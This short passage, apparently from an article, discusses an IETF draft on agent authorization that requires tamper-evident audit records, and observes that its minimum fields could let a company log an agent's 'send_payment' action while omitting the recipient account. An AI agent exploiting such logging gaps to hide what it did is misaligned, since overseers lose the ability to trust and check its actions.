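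Standards may increase the use of protected logs. According to Zhao, the IETF working group's draft on agent authorization requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Its minimum list of fields includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient. Maya's company could meet both requirements with a log that protects the entry for `send_payment` but omits account 7731.
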